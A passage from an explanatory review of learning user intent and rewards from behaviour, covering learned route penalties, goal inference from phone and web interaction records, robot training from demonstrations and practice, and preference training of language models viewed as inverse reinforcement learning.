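| Driving, worldwide | Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
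| Driving, worldwide | Learned | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | Travel time | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | Learned | 55.6% | 75.9% |

The paper reports these gains as 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, relative to the hand-tuned penalties. In absolute terms, the share of exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points for driving and 11 for two-wheelers. The abstract describes both as improvements "at a global scale", but the two-wheeler results cover only nine metropolitan areas.

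### What a matching route leaves open

Most of the gain came from giving every road segment its own adjustable penalty. In the nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of driving routes. Learned penalties that depended only on general road features, such as type and speed limit, raised this to between 45.5% and 46.3%. Adjusting each segment separately raised it to 49.3%, and combining the two approaches raised it to 50.3%.

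These separate rewards partly compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, and the learned reward cancelled the penalty. This improves the recommendations, but the system learned a fact about a gate rather than something drivers care about. If the owner began closing the gate, the app would keep sending people there until someone corrected the map or retrained the model.

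Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions fit the same trips, and that the one they learn will include some rewards that don't reflect what users want. For instance, potential-based shaping could lower the reward for entering a road segment and raise the reward for leaving it by the same amount. This doesn't harm route planning, but it would mislead anyone who took low rewards to show what drivers dislike.

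The drivers were also using navigation, so many of them probably had a recommended route on the screen. A driver who follows it to avoid thinking produces the same record as one who would have chosen that route unprompted. An exact match also does not show that the driver was happy with the route.

A route can also match most drivers and still be wrong for many. If 60 of 100 people travelling between the same two places prefer the motorway and 40 prefer the coast road, recommending the motorway matches 60% of trips, and no single recommendation can match more. Barnes and colleagues learn different costs for different regions but leave differences between individuals to future work.

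### Describing a user's intent in words

A program that sees someone book a flight on their phone could offer to find a hotel for the same dates. To do this, it has to work out the person's goal from a record of screens and taps. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) require the goal to be written as a sentence, so nobody has to list the possible goals in advance.

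Berkovitch and colleagues used data collected to train programs to operate websites and phones. Each record pairs a written task with the screens and actions of a person who carried it out. They reversed the original use of the data by giving the observer the actions and asking for the task. They assume that the person succeeded, and among the records they checked by hand, they excluded those in which the person hadn't done the task. This is a strict form of enactment, since it leaves out clumsy and failed attempts.

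They count two descriptions as a match if carrying out either one would always carry out the other. Someone who buys the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh has bought a train ticket to Edinburgh, but the reverse needn't be true, so those two descriptions match only partially. Two people who had not seen the data before each described 50 records from websites and 50 from Android phones. Berkovitch and colleagues also tested two language models that were leading ones at the time:

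| Comparison | Websites | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator with the recorded task | 80% | 76% |
| One human annotator with the other | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the recorded task | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 with the recorded task | 44% | 59% |

On Android, the annotators agreed with each other much more often than with the recorded task. One cause was that some tasks were already complete when the person started. If someone is told to turn on the Wi-Fi and finds it on, the record shows only a visit to the settings page, so a sensible observer will conclude that they wanted to see the settings. Annotators made similar errors on the websites. One person was asked to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the only such truck was also the cheapest. Both annotators wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck.

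A more capable observer couldn't fix these errors, because the record fits both goals equally well. The examples also show that agreement between annotators is a poor test of whether an inference is right, because people who make the same assumptions about what others usually want will make the same mistakes.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) uses models small enough to run on a phone, so the record of what someone does need not leave the device. One model summarises each screen and action, and a second is trained to write the goal from those summaries. The first model's output also tends to include guesses about what the user wants. The system has it put these guesses in a separate field, then deletes them so they can't mislead the second model.

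Early versions of the second model invented details. Cohen and colleagues traced this to the training labels, which often mentioned things missing from the summaries and so taught the model to add details. Removing those details from the labels raised precision (the share of stated facts that were correct) from 0.756 to 0.814, but lowered recall (the share of true facts included) from 0.773 to 0.746. On websites, the full method had an F1 score of 0.752, compared with 0.653 for the same small model trained to write the goal directly from the record and 0.730 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without special training.

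Experts also wrote their own descriptions of the goal for 100 Android records. The method scored 0.596 against the original tasks and 0.701 against the experts' descriptions. Cohen and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of noise in the original labels, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe what happened on the screen. But an expert's description is itself an inference from the record. A method that reproduces it matches a careful reader's interpretation, and both could be wrong about what the person wanted, as in the truck example.

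### Asking phone users what they wanted

Even the original tasks were assigned, so they aren't quite what the participants wanted. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses more natural data. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 people using their phones over two months and asked them to briefly state their intention whenever they switched apps, which produced 13,149 intentions. Yan and colleagues used language models to generate 59,362 more for training, but tested only on the real ones.

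Researchers trained language models to divide a stream of actions from normal phone use into separate intentions and describe each one. This is supervised goal inference with a sentence as the label, although the people weren't pointing or gesturing. Training raised one model's score from 0.24 to 0.49, and the best model reached 0.50. The score is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the model's description and the label, so 0.50 doesn't mean that half the descriptions were right. In a sample of 100 records, most of the low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details.

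Yan and colleagues also tested systems that try to predict what a person will want next and do it for them. The best complete system finished 22.7% of the tasks, and 47.6% when they gave it the person's real next intention instead of the prediction. Better inference would therefore help a lot, but the system still failed more than half the tasks when it had the correct intention.

The labels can also omit a person's underlying goal. Someone who writes "order a coffee" may have wanted a reason to leave the office, but is unlikely to mention it in a short statement made while switching apps. This omission matters little if a program only orders coffee, but it matters more if the program offers alternatives such as delivery, which would remove the reason to go out.

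### Robots that copy and then practise

The main policy-learning systems in robotics are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start by training them on demonstrations. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) states that imitation alone limits such a model to the quality of its demonstrations. This is roughly right, although the model can leave out the demonstrators' random errors. Demonstrations also contain few examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes.

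The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, therefore added data from the robot's own attempts at each task and from experts who sometimes took over by remote control to correct it. The training method, RECAP, combines these data with demonstrations. According to *ExToken* (2026), which builds on the method, RECAP first trains a value function to predict how well an attempt will go from each situation. It then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action makes the expected result.

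Suppose the value function predicts that a robot holding a crumpled shirt needs another 60 seconds to fold it. Gripping the collar would reduce the expected time to 50 seconds, an advantage of 10, and gripping a sleeve would increase it to 80, a disadvantage of 20. The policy learns from both examples, with labels showing which action was better. When the robot is working, its developers give the policy the label for good actions, and it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. This is still supervised learning, but it no longer treats every recorded action as equally worth copying.

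Physical Intelligence reports that the resulting model can fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso drinks. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. How much of the extra output came from fewer failures, rather than faster work, depends on the original failure rate. Halving a failure rate of 20% raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, which increases output by only an eighth, so most of a doubling would have to come from working faster. If the robot had been failing 60% of the time, fewer failures would account for most of the doubling.

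These are the developer's own results. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its method with other researchers' reproduction of RECAP, because the official code and trained models weren't available when the paper was submitted. It also found that ordinary practice produces fairly few severe failures, so its training deliberately made objects slip or move out of place and recorded how to recover. *WCM* (2026) notes that real-world data is hard to acquire and that failed attempts can damage the robot, so its experiments reuse old records.

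In the first stage, the robot learns to copy people without inferring what they want. Practice then requires a reward, which the developers supply by defining success, for instance by deciding what counts as a folded shirt. Speed and failure rates measure how well the robot meets that definition, but not whether the people in the house would have preferred the shirt on a hanger.

### Language models

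Developers train language models with both imitation and reward inference. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning on answers people have written is behavioural cloning, because it raises the probability of each token the writer chose. It does this whether the answer is good or bad, so developers have to choose the answers carefully.

Developers also collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of these choices is the Boltzmann formula with the two answers as the options. With $\beta = 1$, if people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ 73% of the time, the inferred reward of $A$ is higher by 1. Comparisons determine only such differences, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The rewards therefore can't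 show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

The next step trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model $\pi_0$ that it started as. If $\lambda$ is the weight on staying close, the best policy for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels when answers are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Boltzmann formula for comparisons and trains the policy without a separate reward model. The inferred reward is then implicit in the policy.

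In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models first on preferred answers and then on comparisons, using either DPO or a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then studied the trained models much as an observer studies a person. In one test, a friend asks how their cake tasted, and the language model chooses among eight replies, such as a mild negative or outright praise. A model of human politeness explains these choices by how much weight the language model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a certain balance of the two.

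Murthy and colleagues tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of comparisons and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of comparisons did. A reward inferred from people's comparisons therefore doesn't fully determine the finished model's apparent goals.

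The inferred weights also depend on the politeness model. In a check on commercial language models, the politeness model's average squared error on new choices was 0.03 with the inferred weights and 0.06 with random weights. The inferred weights therefore capture something, but halving the error is fairly weak evidence that they describe how a language model arrives at its replies.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations as IRL

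Murthy and colleagues, citing Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) and Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), view learning from human feedback as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which training recovers the objectives implicit in the behaviour people provide. The same view can apply to written answers. The learner looks for a reward under which the writer's answers are good, then trains a model to earn that reward instead of copying each token.

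In theory, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead of cloning can make only a limited difference. Under the soft Boltzmann model, the log-probability of each token is itself a reward that explains the writing, so a perfect clone already supplies one. Ho and Ermon's result implies that IRL with unlimited examples and no restriction on the reward would produce the same policy as the clone.

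Any practical advantage of inferring a reward over cloning must come from limited data and from assumptions about the reward. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, but the training set contains only one. Cloning lowers the probability of the other answer because it never appears. A learner that can only reward general features, such as reaching the correct result in clear steps, may give both answers the same reward, which would preserve more variety. But if it rewarded the wrong features, such as length, it would start to favour long answers that no writer would have given.

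Methods of this kind can also have the model write its own answers during training, then compare them with the human ones. This is a form of distribution matching, and it exposes the model to its own errors. It is much easier for text than for a robot, because the dynamics are known exactly (each new token is added to the end) and a bad attempt breaks nothing. It takes more computation than cloning, since the model has to generate the answers.

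### What people's use of a system can show

Deployment can show that a system is useful without showing that it has inferred anyone's intent. The inference needs to be more accurate when a mistake would cause more trouble. An unwanted purchase, for example, is harder to deal with than an unwanted suggestion, which takes a moment to dismiss. Yan and colleagues' system therefore asks for confirmation before it acts, and it can discard predictions with confidence below 0.6. They haven't yet tested whether people find the suggestions useful or well timed. *FC-MIR* (2025) reports deploying a similar system, which recognises what a phone user is doing and suggests actions or searches. The paper acknowledges that some suggestions may not be personal enough, because there were no long-term records of real users to test with.

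Once people use a system, its output also changes the behaviour it learns from. Suppose drivers are indifferent between two routes, and the app recommends the first. If 60% of them follow any recommendation and the rest split evenly, 80% will take the first route. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choices with $\beta = 1$ will infer that this route is better by $\log 4$ (about 1.4), although nobody prefers it. That inference favours recommending the route again, and the next trips will seem to confirm the preference.

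Yan and colleagues propose recording whether users accept, reject or revise each suggestion and training on the results. A revision is especially informative, because the user states what they wanted instead. Acceptance is harder to interpret. Someone may accept a suggestion because it is what they wanted, because it is good enough, or because correcting it would take longer than doing the task.

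A company could remove some of this influence by choosing recommendations at random for a small share of users. In the two-route example, randomising would show that drivers follow whichever route appears, so the app had no evidence that they preferred either one. But if people kept choosing the slower route whatever the app recommended, the company still couldn't tell from the records whether they liked the road or had misjudged how long it took.
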